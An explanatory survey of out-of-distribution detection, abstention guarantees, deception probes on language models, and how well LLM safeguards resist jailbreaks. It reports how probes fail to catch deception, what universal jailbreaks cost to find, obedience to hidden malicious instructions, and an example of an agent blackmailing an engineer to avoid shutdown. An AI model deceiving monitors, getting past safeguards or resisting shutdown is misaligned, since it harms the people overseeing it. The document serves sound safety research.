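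Researchers usually report two measures of how well a familiarity score works. AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a random familiar input scores higher than a random outside input. Guessing gives 50% and a perfect score gives 100%. FPR95 is the share of outside inputs that the detector accepts when researchers set its threshold to accept 95% of familiar inputs, so a lower value is better.

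A detection method can have a good AUROC but a poor FPR95. *AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, February 2026) tested five detection methods on Pythia-160M, a small language model, using five collections of outside texts. The paper's own method had the best average AUROC, 86.7%, but its average FPR95 was 55.8%, meaning that when set to accept 95% of familiar texts, it also accepted more than half of the outside ones. On posts from the forum 4chan, its AUROC was 88.0% but its FPR95 was 88.3%, because it rated 5% of the familiar texts as stranger than 88% of the posts.

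A flag is even less likely to be correct when inputs from outside the training distribution are rare. Suppose that 100 of every 10,000 texts are from outside. At the average FPR95, the detector flags about 44 of these and misses the other 56. It also flags 495 of the 9,900 familiar texts, so only about one flag in twelve is correct.

Detection works much better when the training data are narrow. For a model that summarises BBC news articles, Hofmann and colleagues reduced the average FPR95 from 27.8% with the best earlier method to 4.7%. On English-to-French translation, their method's FPR95 was still 70.4%. Earlier methods average the features of all the words in a text, which can hide what is unusual about it. For example, if a familiar text has two words with features $(1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$, and an outside text has $(1,-1)$ and $(-1,1)$, both average to $(0,0)$. The new method learns which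 words to give more weight.

It is unclear which inputs should count as familiar to a large language model. Hofmann and colleagues point out that the models' training data are often secret and extremely broad, and that developers train them in several phases on different data. A text could be common in one phase and absent from the next.

### What no detector can do

A better score could improve these numbers, but only up to a limit. Fang, Li and colleagues proved in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022) that no method works for every combination of familiar and outside inputs. In their set-up, the learner trains only on familiar data, but in use an unknown share $\alpha$ of the inputs comes from an unknown outside distribution. They call detection learnable if the learner's error approaches the lowest error of any available rule as the sample grows, and a single bound on the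 remaining gap holds in all cases.

They found a condition that must hold for this to be possible. Let $R^{\text{in}}(h)$ be the error of a rule $h$ on familiar inputs and $R^{\text{out}}(h)$ its error on outside inputs. Then for every $\alpha$ from 0 up to 1,

$$\inf_h\big[(1-\alpha)R^{\text{in}}(h)+\alpha R^{\text{out}}(h)\big]=(1-\alpha)\inf_h R^{\text{in}}(h)+\alpha\inf_h R^{\text{out}}(h),$$

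where "inf" means the lowest value that the available rules can reach or approach. In plain words, doing as well as possible on familiar inputs must not conflict with doing as well as possible on outside ones.

Any overlap between familiar and outside inputs forces a trade-off between rejecting familiar inputs and accepting outside ones. Suppose that familiar inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 10 on a line, and outside inputs evenly between 8 and 18. A rule that accepts everything up to 10 makes no errors on familiar inputs but accepts 20% of the outside ones. A rule that accepts only up to 8 rejects every outside input but also 20% of the familiar ones. The first rule is better if outside inputs are rare, and the second if they are common. The learner is trained without outside inputs, so it has no way to choose between the rules.

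Fang and colleagues proved that detection can remain impossible even without overlap, when no input could come from both inside and outside the training distribution. However many training inputs the learner has seen, an input that falls in the gaps between them could be from the training distribution or from outside it. For fully connected networks, they showed that detection is learnable in this setting only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images satisfy this condition, but there are about $10^{7398}$ possible colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, so a detector that accepted only images it had already seen would be useless.

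Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) extended the theorems to AUROC in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*. AUROC doesn't depend on the share of outside inputs, so not knowing that share can't be the only obstacle. They also identified cases where detection is learnable, such as when outside images differ clearly from familiar ones in both content and style. They advise designing different detectors for different situations instead of looking for a universal one.

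### Letting the sample size depend on the case

Garov and Chaudhuri replied to the 2022 paper in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*. The original theorems require one sample size that is large enough for every case. Garov and Chaudhuri also consider a learner that keeps collecting familiar examples until it has enough, where "enough" depends on the distribution it happens to face. This makes detection possible in several cases where it otherwise isn't:

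| Assumption about the inputs | Sample size may depend on the case | One sample size for all cases |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar and outside inputs never overlap | Impossible | Impossible |
| A gap of known width separates them | Possible | Possible if the familiar region has a known maximum size |
| No overlap, and one of the two densities is smooth | Possible | Possible if the familiar region has a known maximum size |
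| No overlap, and the familiar region has no dents or holes | Impossible in two or more dimensions | Impossible in two or more dimensions |
| The same, and familiar inputs have a continuous distribution | Possible | Impossible |

The basic method is to accept an input only if the training data rule out its being an outside input. Suppose, for example, that every outside input is more than a distance $\tau$ from the familiar region. Then any input within $\tau$ of a training example is safe to accept. This detector never accepts an outside input, and it rejects fewer familiar inputs as training examples fill the familiar region.

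This method can need an enormous number of examples. If the familiar region is a cube with sides of length 1 in 100 dimensions, and $\tau$ is also 1, each example covers only about $2\times10^{-40}$ of the cube, so covering all of it takes at least $10^{39}$ examples. Natural images fill a much smaller region, which may be why practical detectors work at all. Garov and Chaudhuri likewise suggest that real data and the standard tests have convenient properties that the worst cases lack. But an engineer has to know $\tau$ to use the method, and can't tell from familiar data alone how far away the outside inputs are.

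### Why a confident network may still be lost

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that the popular scores have a more basic fault, in that they do not measure whether an input came from the training distribution. A high class probability means only that the network strongly prefers one of its classes to the others, and a short feature distance means only that the input has features like those of the training examples.

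Researchers trained a network on photos of airplanes, cats and trucks, then tested whether its features could be used to detect photos of dogs as unfamiliar. The network had not been trained to tell dogs from cats, so its features for the two overlapped heavily. The Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 53.7%, barely better than the 50% expected from guessing, although a person who knew only cats would notice that a dog was a different animal.

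A detector that relies on class probabilities can both flag ordinary inputs and miss outside ones. Many ordinary ImageNet photos show several objects, so a network is rightly unsure which label to choose, and a detector may flag them. Li and colleagues found an AUROC of only about 60% for separating such photos from outside ones. Networks are also often confident about outside photos. Across 14 networks trained on ImageNet, scores based on class outputs had an average FPR95 of over 60%.

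Larger networks improve detection, but slowly. Li and colleagues estimated the best that any feature-based detector could do by training a linear classifier on the features of both familiar and outside photos. A real detector would not have the outside photos to train on. Even with features from ViT-G/14 DINOv2, a very large network trained on images from across the internet, this classifier fell more than five points short of a perfect AUROC on a hard test. Li and colleagues call the shortfall irreducible, but it is only an estimate, because a more flexible classifier might find differences that a linear one misses.

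The larger problem was that existing detectors performed much worse than this linear classifier. Much of the gap arose because most features are irrelevant to a given kind of outside input and add noise to the distance. Keeping only the most useful directions raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis score by more than ten points on average. But the directions that were useful for one outside dataset were often bad for another, so an engineer who doesn't know what kind of outside input the system will receive can't tell which directions to keep.

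An obvious remedy is outlier exposure, which means training the network to be unsure about a collection of outside examples. It minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_{\text{in}}}\,\ell(f(x),y)+\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim D_{\text{out}}}\,\ell(f(x'),u),$$

where $\ell$ is the usual loss, $u$ gives every class the same probability, and $\alpha$ now sets how much the outside examples count. This did improve detection on most of the tests with new classes. However, the network's accuracy on shifted versions of familiar objects fell by more than 10%. Training a network to be unsure about unusual images can also make it unsure about an unusual image of a cat.

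Adding an "anything else" class has a similar weakness. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. It correctly put bottles and cans in that class, but not hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines than to cups.

Estimated density doesn't fully address the right question either, though it seems to. In an example Li and colleagues use, familiar inputs follow a bell curve centred on 0 and outside inputs follow one centred on 2, both with standard deviation 1. A perfect model of the familiar density flags inputs far from 0 in either direction and has an AUROC of 85.5%. A terrible model that puts its bell curve far to the left flags the largest values first and gets 92.1%. Outside inputs tend to be larger than familiar ones, so flagging the largest values happens to work better.

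Density may still be a reasonable default. The terrible model does better here only because we know where the outside inputs are, and it would do very badly if they were centred on −2. The best detector depends on what it has to detect, as the impossibility theorems also show.

How much the critique matters also depends on what the detector is for. If a new hospital's slides look different but the classifier still gets them right, flagging them all wastes the pathologists' time. Li and colleagues recommend deciding first whether a system should recognise a shift or cope with it. The decision to abstain should depend mainly on whether the system's answer can be trusted, and an input's familiarity is only indirect evidence of that.

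### Far away but answerable

The training data can determine the answer even for an input that is far from the data. In *Exactness at Inference* (September 2026), Rocha, Dutra and colleagues demonstrated this with the function $\sin(x^2+y^2)$, which repeats as one moves away from the centre. They trained several systems on 1,200 points at distances between 1 and 2.2 from the centre, then tested them at distances between 2.2 and 4.

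The training points cover values of $u=x^2+y^2$ from 1 to 4.84, and the sine repeats every $2\pi$, or about 6.28. Anyone who knows this can work out the answer for $u$ between 7.28 and 11.12 by subtracting 6.28 and looking at the training data. These values of $u$ correspond to points between 2.70 and 3.34 from the centre. Points between 2.2 and 2.70 from the centre are nearer to the training data, but repetition doesn't determine their values. Repetition determines the answer for 56.3% of the test points, which were on average 1.16 from the nearest training point, compared with 0.82 for the rest.

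A detector based on distance therefore tends to abstain on the wrong points. Disagreement among six neural networks was no better a guide, because the networks disagreed more on the points whose values can be worked out from the function's repetition. Their average error was above 4 on both these points and the others, although the function stays between −1 and 1. A program that searched through formulas recovered the sine rule, and its predictions for the points determined by repetition were correct almost to the last digit.

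One counterexample is enough to show that distance from the training data and answerability are different things, but this one is a toy example. Rocha and colleagues chose a function that repeats and a test region that contains the repeats. If they had tested only points between 2.2 and 2.7, distance would not have been misleading. The training data also cover only about 0.6 of a period, so a learner has to know or guess that the function repeats. If it doesn't know this, abstaining far from the data is sensible. A learner that fully trusts the recovered formula can answer everywhere, including at the points that the experiment counts as undetermined.

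The yellow-pixel photos are a less artificial example of the same point, because a learner limited to one-feature rules can label them reliably. Whether a system should abstain depends on which rules it treats as possible, as well as on where the data are.

### Abstaining with a guarantee

Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, turned this idea into an algorithm with a guarantee that holds for any new inputs at all, including ones that an attacker has chosen. The learner gets labelled training examples and a batch of new inputs without labels. It has to decide which of the new inputs to answer. The algorithm, called Rejectron, works like this:

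1. Train a rule $h$ on the labelled examples.
2. Look for another rule that agrees with $h$ on all the training examples but disagrees with it on many of the new inputs that are still accepted.
3. If there is one, reject every input on which the two rules disagree, and go back to step 2.
4. If there isn't, stop and use $h$ to answer the inputs that remain.

The proof that this works assumes that the true rule is one of the rules the algorithm can search. The true rule agrees with $h$ on the training examples, because $h$ gets those right. If $h$ were wrong about many of the accepted inputs, the true rule would disagree with $h$ on all of those inputs, and the search in step 2 would have found the true rule or one that disagrees even more. So when the algorithm stops, $h$ can be wrong about only a few accepted inputs. The algorithm also never rejects a training example, so it rarely rejects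 new inputs of the same kind.

For $n$ training examples, $n$ new inputs and rules of VC-dimension $d$, let

$$\epsilon^*=\sqrt{\frac{8d\ln 2n}{n}}+\frac{8\ln(16/\delta)}{n}.$$

With probability at least $1-\delta$, the system answers at most a fraction $2\epsilon^*$ of new inputs wrongly and rejects at most a fraction $\epsilon^*$ of familiar ones. For $d=20$, $\delta=0.01$ and 100,000 examples, these limits are 28% and 14%, which are too high to be much use. With ten million examples, they fall to 3.3% and 1.6%. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that for some sets of rules the error has to shrink this slowly, like $\sqrt{d/n}$ instead of the usual $d/n$.

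This doesn't contradict the impossibility theorems, for two reasons. Rejectron has the new inputs before it decides which to accept, whereas the learner in those theorems has only data from the training distribution. Rejectron also doesn't have to recognise outside inputs, because it can accept any number of them if it labels nearly all of them correctly.

The guarantee limits how many familiar inputs the system rejects, but not how many unfamiliar ones. In the red-pixel example, suppose the learner considers both $x_1$ and $x_1\oplus x_2$, and every new photo has a yellow pixel. The two rules disagree on all of these photos, so Rejectron makes no mistakes, but only because it rejects every one. To label any of them, the learner would need a reason to exclude one of the rules.

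Another limitation is that the method needs a batch of inputs. An attacker who finds a single mistake can send a thousand near-copies of the same input, which look suspicious only when they are checked together. A website can do this each evening with the day's uploads, but a car can't wait for a batch before it steers. Goldwasser and colleagues also warn against using the method where the training data under-represent a group of people, because the system would reject members of that group more often. They recommend collecting better data instead.

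Later work has reduced some of these drawbacks. The original guarantee is cleanest when some available rule is perfect. *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) covers the case where no rule is perfect. If the system may reject a share $\eta$ of familiar inputs, its error on the new inputs it accepts is at most roughly $(\lambda+\mathrm{err})/\eta$, where $\mathrm{err}$ is its training error and $\lambda$ is again the smallest total error of any single rule on old and new inputs together. If $\lambda$ and the training error are both 0.1%, rejecting 5% of familiar inputs limits the error to about 4%. Rejecting only 1% raises the limit to 20%. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) extends Rejectron to agents that learn by imitation and take many steps, letting them stop when their surroundings no longer behave as they did in training.

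### Testing the whole batch

A system can accept or reject a whole batch of new inputs instead of judging them one at a time. In *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023) require such a system to meet two conditions, each with high probability. It must have low error on the new inputs whenever it accepts them, whatever their distribution, and it must accept them if they have the same distribution as the training inputs.

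Their main method compares statistics. It checks whether the new inputs have nearly the same averages, variances and higher-order statistics, up to some degree $k$, as the training distribution. If they don't, it rejects the batch. Otherwise it fits a polynomial to the training labels and uses the polynomial's sign to label the new inputs. The squared difference between two polynomials is itself a polynomial, so its average depends only on statistics of this kind. If the statistics match, a polynomial that is close to the true rule in training is therefore also close on the new inputs. (The true rule needn't be a polynomial, but polynomials must bound it tightly from above and below.)

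The guarantee assumes nothing about the new inputs, but the algorithms cover only simple rules, such as a single flat cut through the data or a small decision tree, and they assume that the training inputs follow a known distribution, such as a bell curve in every direction. The number of statistics also grows quickly, reaching about 3.7 trillion up to degree 4 for a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels. Klivans and colleagues proved that for some other natural sets of rules, such as those that accept everything inside a convex region, every algorithm of this type needs time exponential in the number of dimensions, although ordinary learning is considerably faster.

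A system can also meet both requirements while rejecting every batch that has shifted even slightly, since it only has to accept batches that have not shifted. *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) shows that judging a whole batch and judging each input are equivalent tasks when the learner must cope with every possible training distribution.

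Neither approach covers today's large networks in practice. Rejectron needs a subroutine that finds the best rule in its set for any labelled data, and nobody knows how to do that reliably for a large network. These results do show that safe behaviour on arbitrary inputs is possible in principle if a system may abstain. The remaining problem is getting useful answers as well.

### When the detector itself meets unfamiliar data

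Developers also want to detect unwanted behaviour inside a language model, such as an intention to deceive. They often use a probe, a simple classifier that takes the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing a text) as input. A probe takes little compute to run, and it might detect something that the model's output doesn't show. But it is also trained on examples, so it can fail on unfamiliar data like any other classifier.

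Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, measured this in October 2026 on Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small model. To train the deception probes, they gave the model true statements with the last few words missing, after an instruction to be either honest or deceptive. The probes read only the statement, which was the same in both cases. These are the best results of the five probes they tried for each behaviour:

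| Behaviour | AUROC on familiar data | Unfamiliar data | AUROC there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | 100% | Same answer, but the situation makes it honest or deceptive | 99.2% |
| Deception | 100% | Role-play with different honest and deceptive answers | 70.6% |
| High-stakes situations | 99.6% | Real conversations with an assistant | 77.4% |
| Agreeing with a user's false claim | 97.6% | The same format, but about arithmetic | 87.9% |

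The probes transferred well to data that resembled the training examples in form. The first deception test, like the training data, kept the answers identical and changed only the context. In the role-play test, the answers differed, and a probe that had looked perfect gave mediocre results. All five probes for high-stakes situations lost 20 to 28 points on real conversations.

Bajwa and Poesio suggest that larger models would do better, citing earlier work in which 70-billion-parameter models reached 96.4% on the role-play data and about 96% on the real conversations. But size probably isn't the whole explanation. In the earlier study of high-stakes probes, the same method scored 88.7% with an 8-billion-parameter model and 91.6% with a 70-billion-parameter one, a far smaller difference than the one Bajwa and Poesio are trying to explain.

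Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, found that probes could even transfer worse as models got larger. On Google's Gemma 3 models, which ranged from 1 to 27 billion parameters, probes trained to detect false answers given on instruction had AUROCs of at least 99.8% on that kind of lie. On the largest model, the same kind of probe scored only 14.7% on answers that contradicted the model's own apparent beliefs. This means it usually gave honest answers higher deception scores than deceptive ones, so a developer would do worse by relying on it than by guessing at random.

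Varied training data fixed a different failure. When Kumar had models answer in styles such as a pirate's, a child's or a poet's, the largest model's probes did no better than chance. Probes trained on ordinary answers plus four of these styles averaged about 98% on four styles left out of training. This suggests the information was in the model all along and the original training data were too narrow. Kumar didn't test whether the same remedy works for unfamiliar kinds of deception, which is the harder problem.

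More encouragingly, *Rift* (2026) describes a probe built on one family of models, Qwen, that detected deception in two other families without training on them. The raw activations of different models can't be compared, so the probe represented each activation by its similarity to 48 shared reference examples. It also worked across languages, and not just because the prompts for lies were longer. Together, these results suggest that probes transfer more easily across models, languages and styles than across kinds of lie.

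It is also unclear what the probes detect. In Kumar's main dataset, the model gave the correct answer in 29% to 41% of the cases where it was told to lie. The probes scored these correct answers as deceptive just as reliably as the real lies. They may have detected an intention to deceive, or only the prompt's request for it. Unprompted deception involves no such request, and developers can't easily collect labelled examples of it because they would first have to catch the model deceiving.

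## How well do the safeguards of language models hold against attackers?

Developers combine training with filters and probes to stop language models from helping people do serious harm, such as making a chemical weapon. A jailbreak is an input that gets past these safeguards, and a universal jailbreak is one reusable method that works on most harmful requests in a domain. Experts now need many hours to break the best safeguards, up from minutes. But testers at the UK government's AI Security Institute say in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that they have found a universal jailbreak for every system they have tested.

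### No exact test for harm

On CIFAR-10, a program can check whether an attack stayed within the pixel limit and fooled the classifier. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* that attacks on language models can't be checked this way. The attacker may send any text, because a dangerous answer is dangerous whatever the prompt. "Harmful" also has no formal definition, and a person without training can't easily tell whether instructions for a weapon would work.

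Researchers therefore usually use another language model to judge the answers. Many of these judges count anything other than a refusal as a success for the attacker, even if the answer is harmless. An attack that fools the model may also fool the judge. And if a defence uses the same judge as its filter, it will get a perfect score regardless of what it lets through.

Adversarial training is also harder for language models than for image models. The search used on images changes pixel values in tiny steps, but text is made of separate words and word fragments, which can't be changed that way. When Rando and colleagues wrote their paper, people were still better than automated methods at finding the worst inputs.

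A safeguard has one advantage over an image classifier, because it only has to prevent one kind of output. But a model could do that by refusing every request, so a measure of safeguards means little unless it also counts the harmless requests they block.

Developers haven't yet agreed on how to rate a jailbreak's severity. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes a draft scale from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The draft is open for comment until 21 December 2026. It scores a jailbreak on how much it adds to what an attacker could already do, how many kinds of task it works for, and how easy it is to find and use.

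### An early attempt at near-perfect reliability

Researchers can avoid the problem of definition by choosing a harm that ordinary people can recognise. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) chose physical injury in fiction. Their system had to add one sentence to a three-sentence story excerpt without introducing an injury. A language model proposed sentences until a classifier accepted one. The team set the classifier to reject about a third of all proposals, and human raters noticed almost no loss of quality.

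The team then used adversarial training, with people doing most of the searching for failures. Contractors wrote about 1,500 examples that fooled the classifier, a language model paraphrased these into about 12,500 more, and contractors produced another 5,000 or so with the help of software. The team retrained the classifier as the examples came in.

Without a filter, 2.4% of the new sentences contained an injury. A classifier trained only on ordinary examples cut this to about 0.003%, based on only two failures. Adversarial training brought the rate to 0.002%, which is too close to 0.003% to tell the two apart, but it halved the rate at which contractors could produce new failures.

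Redwood Research, which ran the project, had hoped to build a system in which nobody could find a failure, but it wrote in a retrospective that September that it had fallen well short. One of the researchers took about 40 minutes to construct a grotesquely violent sentence that the classifier rated as 0.1% likely to contain an injury. A system that fails once in 33,000 ordinary cases can therefore still fail within an hour under deliberate attack.

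Redwood suspected that the classifier had partly learned to recognise the style of the contractors' examples. If so, the training had mostly protected it against those particular attacks, much as KataGo learned to beat one attacker and then lost to the next. But the researchers didn't think their results showed that the goal was out of reach. Their classifier was small, most of the contractors' examples were borderline cases, and they had updated the classifier only once while collecting examples with their best tools.

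### The layers in use today

Current systems still use a classifier to guard a model, but they have more layers. The first is refusal training, in which developers train the model to decline harmful requests and answer harmless ones. Adversarial training adds prompts that have fooled the model before, paired with refusals. A variant disturbs the model's internal activations instead of the text, so developers don't have to search for prompts that fool it. Rando and colleagues point out that none of these methods comes with a guarantee that anyone can calculate.

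Training the model is not enough by itself. The developer Anthropic tried 10,000 artificial jailbreak prompts, including many of the most effective kinds, on its model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 86% succeeded. With added classifiers, 4.4% did, as Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports. The company trained the classifiers as follows:

1. Write down in plain language what is allowed and what isn't, for example recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas.
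2. Have a language model write many prompts and answers of both kinds.
3. Translate these into other languages and rewrite them in the style of known jailbreaks.
4. Train one classifier on the prompts and another on the answers, and include ordinary harmless requests so that they don't block too much.

When a new attack appears, engineers can change the written rules and generate new training data.

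An early version of Anthropic's safeguards withstood an estimated 3,000 hours or more of attacks by 183 people, but it refused too many harmless requests. Anthropic then invited the public to attack a lighter version for a week. Nobody got answers to all eight forbidden questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two, one of them with what Anthropic accepted as a universal jailbreak.

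A weakness of this design was that a prompt and an answer can each look harmless when checked separately. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, replaced the two classifiers with one that reads the answer together with the prompt. This needed more computation, so they added a lighter check that runs first. In the final version, that check is a probe, which reads activations that the model computes anyway. The probe can be oversensitive because a false alarm leads to a check by the classifier instead of a refusal. It sent about 5.5% of traffic to the classifier.

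Training such a probe is awkward, because it has to judge an answer while the model is still writing it, but each training label covers a whole exchange. A harmful exchange and a harmless one may begin with the same words. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a 50% estimate of harm on that shared beginning, although the beginning is harmless. Cunningham and colleagues therefore give the loss at position $t$ the weight

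$$w_t=\frac{e^{z_t/\tau}}{\sum_s e^{z_s/\tau}},$$

where $z_t$ is the probe's harm score, averaged over 16 tokens, and $\tau$ is a constant that they set to 1. If the beginning scores −5 and a later passage scores 3, the later passage counts about 3,000 times as much. The probe can then rate the beginning as harmless at almost no cost, as long as it reacts once the harm appears. In a harmless exchange, a confident false alarm gets nearly all the weight, so training penalises it heavily.

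The table compares the four designs the team tested. A serious break is an attack that gets answers to more than five of the eight test questions, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| Design | Computation relative to the first | Serious breaks | Refused in ordinary use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompt and answer | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
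| One classifier for both | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier first, then a better one | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe first, then probe and classifier together | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the extra computation has fallen from 23.7% to about 1% of the computation needed to run the model, and refusals from 0.38% to 0.05% of requests. Most of the drop in refusals didn't come from the new architecture, because the old design refused only 0.073% when Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt it. A rate of 0.05% is only 500 refusals per million requests, some of them presumably justified.

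The evidence that the last design is more robust is weaker than the evidence that it costs less. If the first and last designs were equally easy to break, a result at least this favourable to the last one would still occur by chance about 15% of the time. Nobody in the paid testing programme found a universal jailbreak for the third design either, but outside experts found one using automated tools and a lot of effort.

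Longer reasoning before the model answers adds another layer of defense. Developers can train a model to work through its rules and any conflicting instructions first, and a monitor can check the reasoning for signs of trouble. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, a technical report from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) write that more reasoning generally makes models harder to jailbreak. The networking company Cisco tested one model, xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast, and found that attackers who could react to its replies succeeded 88% of the time with reasoning switched off and about half as often with it on (Help Net Security, *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds*, 2026). The reasoning takes extra computation on each request.

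Defences that looked good on fixed tests have often failed against adaptive attacks, which are designed to beat a particular defence. In Cisco's tests of 15 models, when attackers could adjust to the model's replies, their success rate rose from about 18% to 73% on Google's Gemini 3 Pro, from a few per cent to nearly 25% on OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and from a few per cent to between 11% and 16% on Anthropic's models. Amazon's three models did better in the adaptive test than in the fixed one, so a ranking based on fixed prompts can overrate or underrate a model.

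### What a break costs in hours and dollars

Every system the UK AI Security Institute tested eventually failed, so the effort needed to break a system is a more useful measure. The institute compared two leading systems, released six months apart, on requests about biological misuse. Its experts needed 10 minutes to break the first and more than 7 hours to break the second, roughly a 40-fold difference.

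The figure of 40 is a very rough measure of progress, because it compares only two systems and the 10-minute attack was already publicly known. Protection is also uneven. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by a member of the institute's team, described a model that took about 5 hours to break on biological misuse but 10 minutes on other harmful requests. Models from different developers took between 30 minutes and 5 hours to break. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, were about 15 times easier to break than closed ones.

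In a public competition, more capable models weren't much better at resisting attacks. Their scores on hard science questions accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance. The institute attributes the improvement mainly to developers' work on safeguards.

Timm and colleagues tried to express robustness in dollars. In July 2026 they built 1,000 attacks by randomly combining known techniques, and an experienced tester built another 500. They tested these attacks on four leading models, using requests about cyberattacks and about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. They called an attack universal if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in one domain.

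| Model | Universal jailbreaks, random | Universal jailbreaks, expert | Estimated cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 of 1,000 | 385 of 500 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 of 1,000 | 231 of 500 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |

The $58 and $278 are simple averages, the amount spent on the random search divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. A real attacker needs only one, so the team also modelled somebody who tries each candidate on 8 requests, drops it if it fails on more than half, tests the survivors on about 100, and stops at the first success. The expected cost is

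$$\bar c\,\big[8+\bar s\,(103-8)\big]\cdot\frac{n}{\sum_v w_v}\cdot r .$$

Here $\bar c$ is the average price of one attempt, $\bar s$ is the average chance that a candidate survives the first check, $n$ is the number of candidates, and $w_v$ is the chance that candidate $v$ passes both checks. The last factor, $r$, raises the cost if the successful candidates are near-copies of one another. This method puts the cost of a universal jailbreak at $102 to $206 for Grok 4.5, depending on the domain, and $307 to $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

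For the two models that withstood the attacks, the sum in the formula would be zero and the cost infinite. The team instead used the standard rule that if none of $n$ random candidates works, one can be 95% confident that fewer than about $3/n$ of all such candidates would. With 1,000 candidates that is 3 in 1,000, so an attacker would expect to try at least 333 to find one that works.

The resulting $14,200 mainly reflects how long the team searched. It is the same for both models in all five domains, and also for Grok and Gemini in biology, where the random search found nothing. The true cost could be far higher, but a cleverer attacker could pay far less, because the figure applies only to random combinations of these techniques.

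Timm and colleagues excluded attacks that adapt to the target, which they say work best against the most robust models. They assumed that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software, and counted the price of running the models but not the risk that a developer notices hundreds of failed attempts and closes the account. They also didn't check whether the answers were correct. That could matter, since Cunningham and colleagues found that a model's accuracy on hard science questions fell from 74% to 49% with one jailbreak and 32% with another. But Timm and colleagues cite newer research in which this loss of accuracy disappears as models become more capable.

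Later models still vary widely in how well they resist attacks. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* covers tests that the startup Gray Swan published in December 2026. One tested whether models obey malicious instructions hidden in material they read. Google's Gemini 4 Argon obeyed within 15 attacks 2.3% of the time, while an open-weight model from Nvidia did so 94.3% of the time. Gray Swan also found that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure.

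### A fixable gap or a standing limit?

In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI argues that every weakness it found belongs to a known class of attack, and that other developers already run defences against each class. It concludes that security today is "a choice, not a limit of technology". This is convincing for the attacks it tested, since two of the four models resisted all of them. FAR.AI doesn't claim that those two models are secure against other attacks.

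Davies is more pessimistic, although he agrees that better safeguards come from investment. In two years his team had broken every model it tried, including the well-defended ones, and whenever defenders improved, the attackers did too. He thinks developers are "a long way from cracking it" when it comes to stopping determined attackers. Two months after his talk, the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated method that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, so breaking them may not continue to require hours of expert time.

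The unbroken record of successful attacks is strong evidence that nobody has yet built a capable language model with worst-case robustness against misuse. It is much weaker evidence that nobody can, because we would see the same record if good enough safeguards were possible but still unfinished. If there were a fixed limit close to today's systems, we would expect the effort needed to break them to stay flat as developers invested more, but it has risen from minutes to hours. Vassilev's theorem about program length doesn't settle whether such robustness is possible.

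Even if individual developers can fix their models, attackers can choose which model to attack. Safeguards that cost $14,200 to break on one model do little against somebody who can break another for $58, or download an open-weight model and remove its safeguards. The institute argues that strong safeguards on the leading models give society time to prepare, because dangerous abilities usually appear in those models first and spread later. In 2025 it estimated that open models were four to eight months behind closed ones.

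## Does good conduct learned in training carry over to new situations?

A model can behave badly without any attacker. For example, an AI agent that handles a company's email might blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down, although nobody asked it to. Developers train models not to behave this way, but they can train on only a sample of the situations a model will meet. In some experiments good conduct carried over to situations very unlike the training examples, and in others it didn't. Bad conduct learned in training can carry over too. Nobody can yet reliably predict how widely conduct learned in training will carry over, and measuring this is getting harder because models often recognise tests.

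### Competent play towards the wrong goal

A tumour classifier that fails at a new hospital is inaccurate. An agent, which takes a series of actions, can also fail in a new situation by remaining competent but pursuing a goal its developers didn't intend. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of this.

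Their main example uses CoinRun, a simple video game. The player starts at the left of a level, has to avoid enemies and obstacles, and gets a reward only for reaching a coin. The team trained an agent by reinforcement learning, which makes actions that lead to reward more likely. The levels varied randomly, so the agent couldn't memorise a route, but the coin was always at the right-hand end. After training, the team put the coin in random places. The agent still dodged the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

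"Get the coin" and "go right" earn the same reward on every training level, so this is the red-pixel problem with goals in place of labels. An agent that only goes right will hit many coins by accident, so raw success rates are misleading. In *CoinRun* (2023), a later paper on the same game, an agent trained on 100,000 levels got the coin in 59.13% of test levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The difference could easily come from the trained agent being better at avoiding monsters and lava.

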